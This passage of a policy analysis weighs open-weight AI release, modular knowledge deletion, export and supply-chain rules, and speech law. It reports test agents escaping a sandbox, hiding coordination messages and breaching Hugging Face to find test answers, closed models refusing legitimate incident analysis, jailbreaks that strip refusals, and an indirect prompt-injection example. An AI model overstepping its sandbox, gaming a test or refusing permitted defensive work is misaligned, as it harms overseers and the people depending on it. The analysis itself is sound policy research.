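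They then trained a model of 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering, and general performance stayed close to normal. The model also resisted about as well as a filtered one when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge with further training. A rival method tries to remove a subject from a finished model, but further training restored almost all of the knowledge, so the method had only suppressed it.

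GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels. This matters because no company can correctly label everything it collects from the internet. A filter lets unlabelled virology text into the whole model, whereas GRAM still directs much of it to the right module.

The results also looked encouraging as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers measured how much of a normal training run it would take to match a model's remaining performance on a deleted subject. By that measure, larger models lost more of the subject than smaller ones did, but they were still better at it in absolute terms. An attacker cares about what a model can do, so a large model with its virology module deleted might still be more useful than a small one trained on virology.

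Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the research preliminary and says the company may never use GRAM in its own products. The largest model tested was more than 500 times smaller than K3. The researchers measured how well their models predicted text but did not test whether the models could help someone do harmful work. They also have not yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions.

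Some dangerous knowledge may also be impossible to separate from useful knowledge. K3.1 Pro remained good at writing exploits even without the security material. Maier notes that Moonshot removed that material at two later stages of training. K3's initial training came earlier, so this was not a full test of filtering. But hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. Filtering seems more promising for biology, where *Deep Ignorance* removed the dangerous material without visible damage to the model's other abilities.

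## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

An open release gives attackers and defenders the same model on the same day. In software, defenders can still gain more than attackers, and are much more likely to if they have already spent some months using a comparable model to fix flaws. In biology, attackers may gain more, because a better model does little to speed up the slowest parts of the defence.

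### What each side has to show

The signatories of the letter on Nvidia's site expect wide access to help defenders, who need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei, on Anthropic's site, thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. The answer depends on who gains more from the same capability, how quickly each side can use it, and at what cost. A security team that can use a better closed model gains little from an open one, while a criminal whom the closed models refuse may gain a lot. The letter's case is therefore strongest where closed models also refuse to help defenders.

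*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) gives reasons to expect defenders to gain more than attackers. They outnumber attackers, own far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. They also have more reason to adopt AI quickly, since a skilled team of attackers can already get into any organisation it wants by traditional methods. Saxe adds that AI has for several years been able to help criminals deceive people, but has not transformed how criminals work.

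Defenders have these advantages as a group, but a hospital with two IT staff may have none of them. Much of Saxe's argument also supports wide access to monitored closed models, because he expects attackers to avoid models whose developers watch for misuse. He accepts that attackers can remove an open model's safety training and train it further for hacking, but he still wants American companies to release more open weights.

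The signatories also claim that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. That works better for ordinary software than for models, because a company installs a fix for its web server to protect itself, whereas an attacker can keep using the unfixed model. Outsiders can also find flaws without the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects) in closed models from xAI and Google. Those companies can patch the models on their own servers.

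### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring a model to turn a real software flaw into a working attack (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, a sealed environment from which they could install software packages but not browse the internet.

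According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 July the agents began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplied the packages to reach the internet. They also left messages on the server to share passwords and techniques. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 700 took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). The figure comes from researchers at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI.

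Once online, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to the test. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. The next day another uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return their own private files, including more credentials. Agents then found a way to run commands on those servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

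By 13 July the agents had downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the activity. Staff removed the intruder and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. Its own responders had traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run on 27 June and advised that nobody needed to stop it. The signatories of the industry letter warned that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and in this case OpenAI also missed the failure.

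Hugging Face then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Most of the intruder's actions had led nowhere, and to separate real damage from decoys, the team needed a model that would read real attack commands and malicious code. The team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but Hugging Face said they "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The models' safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

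So the team ran a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed on the team's own hardware. The model helped the team decode most of the hidden commands, rebuild the timeline and list the credentials that the agents had touched. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that this took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attacker data or stolen credentials left the company's systems.

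### What follows from the incident

The incident is good evidence that closed models refused too much. Refusals also led security vendors to adopt self-hosted open models, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026). In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that refusals slow the response to live attacks. Willison found that Claude Fable 5 would not even proofread his article about the breach.

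AI companies had a reason to be strict. Soni and Singh reported for Reuters that attackers in recent breaches had persuaded models that they were doing legitimate defensive work. CEPA quotes Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, as saying that the first steps of attacking and defending a network look exactly the same.

The incident is also good evidence for keeping a capable model on one's own hardware. Even if Anthropic's models had done all the work, Hugging Face would have had to send Anthropic logs that contained credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know whose models had attacked it, and if it had turned to OpenAI, it would have given the evidence to the company responsible.

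A local model is also safe from sudden loss of access. In June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cyber safeguards, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the decision.

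Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, went further, telling Forlini that open models are the fastest way to give every defender what attackers already have. But his business depends on open models, and one successful investigation cannot show that releasing them helps defence on balance. The attacking agents ran on closed models with the safeguards off, so the incident does not show what criminals do with open weights. Hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

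David Sacks instead concluded that American companies should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models readily handle. Doing so would not require anyone to release weights.

The work also did not require a Chinese model. GLM-5.2 was capable and available in July, but Reflection's Beam offered an American alternative by October. The attack did not come from China either. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that the intruding model ran on American chips, in an American data centre, for an American company.

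### Vetted access to closed models

If a model refuses too many requests because it cannot identify its users, the developer can verify customers' identities and relax the safeguards for defenders. Before the breach, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme already let verified defenders use GPT-5.5 for work such as malware analysis, but OpenAI added Hugging Face only afterwards (OpenAI, 2026).

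Anthropic expanded its own programme in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its general models block most cyber work by design, and offers approved customers three levels of access:

- **Defense Access** covers incident response and malware analysis, the kind of work Hugging Face needed. Individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
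- **Red Team Access** lets organisations develop exploits and attack systems with the owner's permission. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
- **Specialized Access** covers authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and sets no target time.

Two days is fast for a background check, but OpenAI's agents took under 13 hours to gain control of several groups of Hugging Face's machines. A defender therefore has to apply before an attack, just as it would have to set up a local model in advance. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists further limits. Approved users may still have some requests refused, and Anthropic normally keeps their data to watch for misuse and can withdraw their access. A security firm needs separate approval to serve clients, and it cannot yet sell a product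 that lets customers prompt the model directly.

| | General closed model | Closed model with vetted access | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing a live attack | Often refuses | Usually helps | Usually helps |
| Where the logs go | To the provider | To the provider, which normally keeps them | Nowhere |
| Can the defender lose access? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How an attacker gets the same help | By getting past the safeguards | By passing the identity check or stealing an account | By downloading the weights |

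Vetted access weakens the letter's argument because it gives defenders much of the benefit without giving attackers the same tool. The argument still partly holds, because some defenders cannot share their data and others will not apply until they need help. Closed models are also becoming less restrictive. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are just as strong. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI announced a model in November specifically for finding and patching flaws.

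### Finding and fixing software flaws

Defenders and attackers can use the same model to search the same code. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, but the defender has to confirm each flaw, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and get every user to install it. A model can help with every step, but people still do much of the checking and installing.

Figures for 2026 suggest that maintainers are fixing software flaws more slowly than AI models are finding them. When the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models, 217 were marked "fixed" and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% were therefore listed as fixed. The true share may be higher if maintainers have repaired flaws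 without telling Anthropic, and many of the reports may be too recent for maintainers to have acted on them.

Large companies have the staff to fix flaws faster than a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program can. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

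Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports VulnCheck's estimate that the share of known flaws exploited by attackers has so far stayed near 1.4%. But the number of recorded flaws passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025, so a steady share means the number exploited has also roughly doubled.

A head start matters because maintainers need time to fix flaws. If a new model can find 1,000 flaws in a program and the program's maintainers can fix 50 a week, fixing them all takes 20 weeks.

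| When attackers get an equally good model | Flaws already fixed | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | 0 | 1,000 |
| Two weeks later | 100 | 900 |
| Five months later | 1,000 | 0 |

Z.ai first announced a two-week delay for GLM-5.3's weights, according to Axios, and UK AISI's July estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking is a range that includes five months. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls such a period a "defender's window". The example favors defenders because it assumes they start on the first day and users install every fix immediately. Attackers can also study a published fix to learn what was wrong, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox in Epoch AI's test. But maintainers would fix the worst flaws first, and attackers would not find all 1,000 right away.

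Defenders can stay safe without fixing everything. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites experts who argue that established security controls can largely contain AI hacking. The Hugging Face breach partly supports their view. The agents relied on passwords that people had left in public, and cancelling those would have closed one route. But the agents also used previously unknown flaws, so routine security measures alone might not have kept them out.

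For software, then, who gets access to a model first matters more than whether it is eventually open. Defenders gain most from new code, which they can check before anyone else sees it. Even a long head start won't protect old devices and neglected programs that nobody will fix, and these are where attackers gain most.

### Attack and defence in biology

Amodei's main example of an advantage for attackers is biology. He fears that someone might make a pandemic weapon quickly from widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December, after trials, and most of the world's population waited longer for a dose. A better AI model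 could have saved little time on the design, so to deliver vaccines much sooner it would have had to speed up trials, manufacturing and distribution.

The best reply is that attackers face slow steps too. They have to obtain or build the virus, grow it, keep it stable and find out whether it works, all without getting caught or infected. Written instructions do not replace laboratory experience. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and laboratories in the 1990s, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody. Many companies that make DNA to order also check orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens.

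Some defences also work before anyone has identified the virus. Good respirators, air filters and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air can reduce the spread of any airborne infection, and monitoring sewage can reveal an unfamiliar one early. A country that had widely adopted these measures could slow an outbreak before a vaccine was ready.

This reply gives reason to think a catastrophe is less likely, but it gives only limited support to the letter's claim. Governments have to buy respirators and fit air filters in advance, and open weights would do little to speed that up. These defences reduce the harm from releasing a dangerous model, but they don't make the release useful to defenders. Aum's failure is only partly reassuring, because anthrax and botulism do not spread from person to person as a pandemic virus would. An attacker with a contagious virus would not need to produce or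 spray large amounts of it.

The disagreement therefore depends on what holds biological attackers back. A capable open model would change little if they mainly lack laboratory skill and materials. But if they lack knowledge that an expert could supply by explaining why each step failed, the model could help a few of them a great deal, while vaccine makers would still be waiting for trials and factories. Vetted access would suit vaccine research well, since researchers usually work for institutions that a developer can verify and rarely need an answer within hours.

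## What a restriction on American companies would do, and whom it would bind

Restricting a capable open model that helps attackers more than defenders makes people safer only if the restriction changes what attackers do. The measures US officials have considered would mostly change what law-abiding American companies do. Export rules can't stop a company from downloading a model. Supply-chain rules could stop American companies from hosting or using one, but criminals abroad could keep using it, and foreign armies could keep training their own.

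### The Entity List

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that may not receive certain American goods, software or technology without a licence. The *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, states that the bureau has no jurisdiction over imports and that a listing does not prohibit purchases from the listed company. Americans may still deal with the company, although the bureau regards this as a "red flag" and advises caution. This guidance does not support Axios's report in July that adding Chinese AI laboratories to the list would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license".

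Z.ai's parent company is already on the list. In January 2025, the department added ten companies from the Zhipu group, which uses the Z.ai brand, because their AI research advanced China's military modernisation, according to the Federal Register (2025). Applications to export to them face a presumption of denial. But the listing did not stop Hugging Face and Coinbase from using Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026.

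Listing Moonshot would restrict what Americans could send to the company, but they could still download its models. A cloud company could pay Moonshot for the right to host K3, but its lawyers would have to check that its engineers sent Moonshot no controlled technology. Some companies would decide that the model was not worth the trouble.

Export law has restricted use in one related case. The law firm Crowell & Moring interpreted Commerce Department guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips as effectively prohibiting Americans, as well as foreigners, from using them. The guidance relies on a rule against dealing in illegally exported items. Officials accuse Moonshot of training on chips it was not authorised to obtain, so they might try to extend that reasoning to its models. They would first have to show that the weights fall under the export rules, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable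 an Export?* notes that those rules exempt widely published software. Even the Biden administration's short-lived rule on exporting model weights exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

### Supply-chain rules

The Commerce Department's power over information and communications technology and services (ICTS) suits the purpose better because it covers technology entering the country. The department's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024) lets officials act against technology that poses an undue risk and that a company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction designed, developed, made or supplied. Axios reported that in the summer of 2025 the department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, before colleagues stopped them.

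Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes using this power to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs, and cites two precedents.

In June 2024 the department barred Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling or updating its software in the United States. Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and antivirus software has privileged access to the machines it protects. People who kept using their existing copies broke no law, but the measure still worked because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. Downloaded weights keep working without them, so a similar rule against Moonshot would hardly affect companies that already had K3.

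The other precedent is the January 2025 rule on internet-connected cars, which prohibits certain vehicle technology from any company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A similar rule for models could cover sensitive uses, such as running a power grid, without restricting retailers. The car rule exempts most open-source software, but it defines that software by its human-readable source code, so weights published alone would probably not qualify.

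Any ICTS rule would also have to survive a court challenge. The programme rests on an emergency order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president restrict foreign transactions. The law's Berman Amendment bars controls on "informational materials", and federal judges relied on it in 2020 to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether model weights qualify, although, according to Harvard Law Review, a company raised a similar argument against the June order restricting Anthropic's models. The argument would be stronger for a free download than for a host's contract with Moonshot.

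### Sanctions and trade complaints

The Treasury can also use IEEPA to put a company on its own sanctions list, after which Americans generally may not do business with it. If it listed Moonshot, American customers could no longer pay for the company's API, and large American hosts could not sign the agreement that K3's licence requires. The law is less clear for a retailer running a free copy. The government could argue that relying on Moonshot's licence counts as dealing in its property, and the retailer could cite the Berman Amendment in reply.

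Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened such sanctions in July. By 18 November, officials had "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. That description leaves out the Zhipu listing, which the Biden administration made in its last days.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* says that using national security law to protect one company's intellectual property is an abuse of that law. It recommends that companies with such complaints go to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing products from the American market. That route may not work for model weights, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's power over imported "articles" does not extend to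 digital files sent over the internet.

### Liability, warnings and federal purchasing

In 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would have allowed American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Nobody can guarantee that a large language model is secure, so most hosts would probably have dropped the models. The order would have reversed current practice at Microsoft. Just Security quotes the company's documentation as saying that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and that customers are responsible for assessing the risk. Officials rejected the order that year, but in August 2026 Axios still listed it among the tools the government could use.

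The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office also considered a public warning about Chinese AI laboratories. A warning has no legal force, but a bank that ignored one and then suffered a breach would struggle to defend its decision. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, expected both Congress and the administration to signal that companies should avoid Chinese models (Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* (2026)).

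Procurement rules govern what the government itself buys. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over 'threat'* (2025). A federal council would publish a list of prohibited models, and exemptions would most likely cover research and testing, according to TechRadar's *New bill could see DeepSeek and Chinese AI models banned*. The Commerce Department and the Navy had banned DeepSeek before the bill was introduced.

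A procurement rule would affect many more companies if it covered contractors' own use of the models. Two analysts quoted in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* considered this more workable than a ban. A company that earned a tenth of its revenue from federal contracts might drop Chinese models everywhere, because keeping two systems would cost more than the Chinese models saved. Voluntary guidance can also become a contract condition. A government standard for protecting sensitive information began as guidance and is now compulsory for defence contractors, and Just Security suggests that standards for testing AI models could become compulsory in the same way.

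Other bills target Chinese developers. Senators from both parties introduced the BLADE Act in August 2026 to deter foreign companies from distilling American models (Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Hagerty Lead Colleagues in Introducing Bill* (2026)). In April, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed identifying Chinese and Russian companies that distill American models and considering them for the Entity List and emergency sanctions (Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026)). Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

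### Disclosure and the House inquiries

The disclosure plan reported in November would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Companies could keep using the models, but they would have to justify doing so to customers and politicians. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed the plan, but Reuters could not establish whether it was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

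Customers would learn little from a label about the danger to them. "Uses a Chinese model" would describe both a retailer that sends customers' addresses to a server in China and one that summarises product reviews on its own machines. Just Security, despite favouring restrictions, says labels would be meaningless without public test results.

Two House committees have already applied similar pressure to individual companies. In April 2026 they wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, asking which Chinese models the companies used, why they chose them and what contact they had with the developers (Semafor). The committees also asked the staff involved to attend a briefing. *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) accused both companies of building products on "Chinese Communist AI models" and threatening critical infrastructure.

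The committees' letter to DoorDash in July was milder. It acknowledged that companies may choose Chinese models for their low cost, good performance and flexibility, and asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive uses. The two committees published different versions of one sentence about companies' reliance on these models. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) says the government should "scrutinize" that reliance, while the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) says the government should "reduce" it by making American open models better.

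A committee can put companies on the defensive by questioning them publicly, even though it cannot prohibit a model. Airbnb told Reuters in November that its AI relied "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that approved American providers ran the few Chinese models it used.

### Whose conduct would change

Premises 3 and 4 of Amodei's argument concern people whom a ban on business use would not affect. The table shows how each measure would apply to an American retailer that self-hosts a Chinese model, a criminal group abroad that rents its hardware, a person in the United States who downloads a copy from a mirror site, and a rival state's military.

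| Measure | American retailer | Criminal group abroad | Person using a mirror site | Rival military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | May use the model but might avoid it | No change | No change | Its suppliers find American technology harder to buy |
| Supply-chain rule for hosts | No change | Has to avoid American hosts | No change | No change |
| Supply-chain rule for business use | Has to stop | No change | No change | No change |
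| Sanctions on the developer | Cannot pay the developer; free use is uncertain | No change | Free use is uncertain | Its suppliers may lose revenue |
| Liability for hosts | Depends on whether "hosting" includes self-hosting | May lose some American hosts | No change | No change |
| Official warning | Might switch models | No change | No change | No change |
| Procurement rule | Might have to stop if it sells to the government | No change | No change | No change |
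| Disclosure rule | Has to publish its use and might switch | No change | No change | No change |

The restriction would change the retailer's conduct most, although the retailer's use of the model was not helping anyone attack a hospital. The criminal group already risks prison for extortion, so an American rule about which model it may use would hardly deter it. The group could keep its copy of the weights and rent servers in another country.

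A rule on business use would not cover someone who has downloaded a model from a mirror site, though the law already forbids any crime that person might commit with it. Congress could extend the rule to individuals, but the government would then have to find that person's download among a great many others, most of them by students, hobbyists and researchers.

For the rival military, premise 3 holds almost completely. American retailers have nothing to do with the secret military model in Anthropic's example, though they could still help fund its developer. Menlo Ventures' figures imply that businesses spend about $4.5 billion a year on open models, including about $2.8 billion on Kimi. If Moonshot received 30% of all the Kimi spending, the largest share it has sought from cloud companies for K3, it would earn more than $800 million a year, about four times its annual recurring revenue in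 May 2026.

This is an upper limit, because companies that self-host pay Moonshot nothing and the cloud companies had not agreed to its terms. Investors and the Chinese state could also replace lost revenue. But if the concern is that American customers help pay for a rival's next model, the government could restrict payments to the developer and still allow free use.

### Attackers who work through American companies

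Amodei wrote only that bad actors are "unlikely" to be legitimate American businesses, which does not rule out criminals who work inside them or buy from them. An employee could misuse a model on the company's servers, or an intruder could take over the servers. Extremists are also a concern. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites findings by a government-backed research centre that they are increasingly using AI models without safety guardrails.

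A ban on American hosts would make misuse less convenient for some of these people. Using a hosted model requires an account and a small payment, while running a private copy of K3 requires technical skill and about $72 an hour. Someone with little skill or patience might give up. Others would move to a foreign host or the developer's own service, where American police would find it harder to get records. An American host can close an abusive account and comply with a court order. Requiring hosts to check large customers and watch for attacks would therefore address this misuse more directly and let the retailer keep its model.

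A ban might also affect attackers indirectly. Chinese developers release weights partly to win users, so losing the American market could lead them to release fewer models, leaving attackers with fewer new ones to download. This is the most plausible way for a ban on lawful use to reduce unlawful use. But the developers would still have customers in the rest of the world, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to want Chinese models used widely. Models already released would remain available.

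### Enforcing a ban

A ban would be easiest to enforce against the companies least likely to misuse a model. Large companies have auditors, lawyers and employees who might report a violation, and many would comply without an inspection. K3's licence would also help enforcement, because it requires the largest commercial products to display the model's name.

Other users would be harder to reach. The weights are available from public repositories and through torrents, and a company can run them in a data centre with no internet connection, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out. An individual could use a virtual private network to get past a block on a Chinese app, although restrictions on app stores and payments would still deter many people. A company might run the model through a foreign subsidiary, but it could then face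 identity checks by cloud providers and American rules that apply abroad.

The government could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove the main public copies. That would stop some casual downloads but leave existing copies in place. A strict ban on business use would have denied Hugging Face the model it used to investigate the July attack.

### What counts as a Chinese model

The Atlantic Council, a think tank, asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a modified version that someone later hosts in Europe. Companies already use models that raise these questions:

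- **A compressed copy.** Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2 comes from an American company, but nearly all of its abilities come from Z.ai's training.
- **A model with further training.** The weights of Anysphere's Composer 2 come partly from Moonshot's work and partly from Anysphere's own.
- **A distilled model.** An American company could train a new model on a Chinese model's answers. The result might share its habits and mistakes but would contain none of its weights.

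A rule could cover any model that contains Chinese weights, however much someone has changed them. Such a rule would be fairly clear, and it would match the ICTS wording about technology "designed" or "developed" by a company under an adversary's jurisdiction. But it would also cover Composer 2, might discourage American companies from improving open models, and would miss distilled models.

Customs officials face a similar problem with goods made in several countries, and often ask where the last "substantial transformation" took place. That test might classify Composer 2 as American. Officials would need a threshold for how much further training counts as substantial. If the threshold were a tenth of the computing used to train the original model, a company could use slightly more than that and relabel the model as American, even if the further training had removed none of its flaws.

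The right definition depends on the purpose of the ban. If officials fear hidden flaws in the weights, the definition may need to include compressed or retrained copies, which may still contain those flaws. If they mainly want to prevent payments to Moonshot, the origin of the weights matters little when nobody is paying for them.

### Whether published weights are protected speech

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has warned that a ban could raise First Amendment issues, because anyone can get the weights online. Lawyers disagree about how strong this objection is.

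The best-known precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. Export rules required him to get a licence, which the State Department refused. A federal appeals court ruled that the program's source code was protected speech, because cryptographers use code to express scientific ideas. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before a new ruling, so the opinion has no legal force. Other courts adopted much of its reasoning. But in 2001 one of them upheld an order against distributing code for breaking DVD copy protection, even though it accepted that the code was speech.

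Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that these cases do not cover weights. Programmers can read source code, but even an expert cannot learn much by reading billions of numbers. In his view, weights mainly tell a machine what to do. The digital rights group EFF, which represented Bernstein, disagrees. In its response to the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, it argues that limits on access to AI raise the same concerns as the old limits on encryption.

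A ban on use falls partly within an exception that Rozenshtein allows. He accepts that restricting weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, much as banning a video game would violate players' rights even though nobody reads the game's machine code. He adds that most people use AI through the cloud and do not need the weights, but that point is weaker if the government also stops American hosts from offering the model. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source and that this right protects AI outputs.

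Supreme Court decisions give some support to both sides. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that made Americans request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it. In January 2025 it upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose American distribution and hosting. The Court relied on the government's concern about the app's collection of user data. The government could make a similar argument about Moonshot's own service, but not about a model that sends no data to China.

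A ban's chances in court would depend partly on the government's stated reason for it. A rule that kept models with measured security flaws out of power stations would have a good chance, because it would regulate what the software does. A general ban would be more vulnerable if officials defended it by citing the models' answers about Tiananmen Square, because the government would then be restricting software for the views in its output.

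The disclosure plan could face its own First Amendment challenge, because the amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that state rules requiring AI companies to publish information may violate it. Courts have generally been more tolerant of required statements that are factual and uncontroversial. "This service uses Qwen" probably comes close to that standard, although a company could object that the government requires the statement to embarrass it.

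## Risks that reach the public through law-abiding companies

A law-abiding company can harm its customers without any malicious employee or user if the model it runs is easy to trick, writes unsafe code or serves someone else's purposes. Amodei's qualifier about dangerous capabilities does not exclude such models. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, scored lowest of the seven models that CAISI compared on two hacking tests, so by that measure it has no unusual hacking ability. Researchers have still found serious security weaknesses in it.

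The fullest official case for restricting business use is the November 2026 investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Some of its evidence concerns misuse by criminals, including break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The committees also cite an estimate, reported by Bot Mutiny, that about $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. Both are reasons to worry about releasing capable weights, but neither involves an American company using a model lawfully, so they don't count against Amodei's premise that the bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. The harder cases for his argument are those in which a law-abiding company's use of a model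 exposes the public to harm.

### Data sent to China

Only a Chinese developer's own service routinely sends American data to China, where the law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. This exposes the data even if the model works perfectly.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated models from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, and warns that Chinese systems may process millions of fragments of proprietary American code each day. How much of that code reaches Chinese companies depends on who runs the models. If an American host runs Zhipu's model, Zhipu receives none of the code. IANS reports that the House committees also consider a company much less likely to send its users' data straight to China if it runs the model on American servers.

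Self-hosting therefore removes nearly all of this risk. A company can still leak data through the software around the model, but that is also true with American models. A rule against sending sensitive data to services under Chinese jurisdiction would address the risk and let Airbnb keep its assistant. A general ban would add no protection for companies that already keep their data in the United States.

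### Hidden instructions

Companies increasingly use models as agents that read emails, websites and documents and act on them. CAISI describes agent hijacking, also known as indirect prompt injection, as an attack in which someone hides instructions in that material. For example, a hotel's assistant might open a guest's email that contains an instruction in white text to forward the day's bookings to an outside address. The hotel intends no harm, and the attacker needs only the hotel's email address to attempt this.

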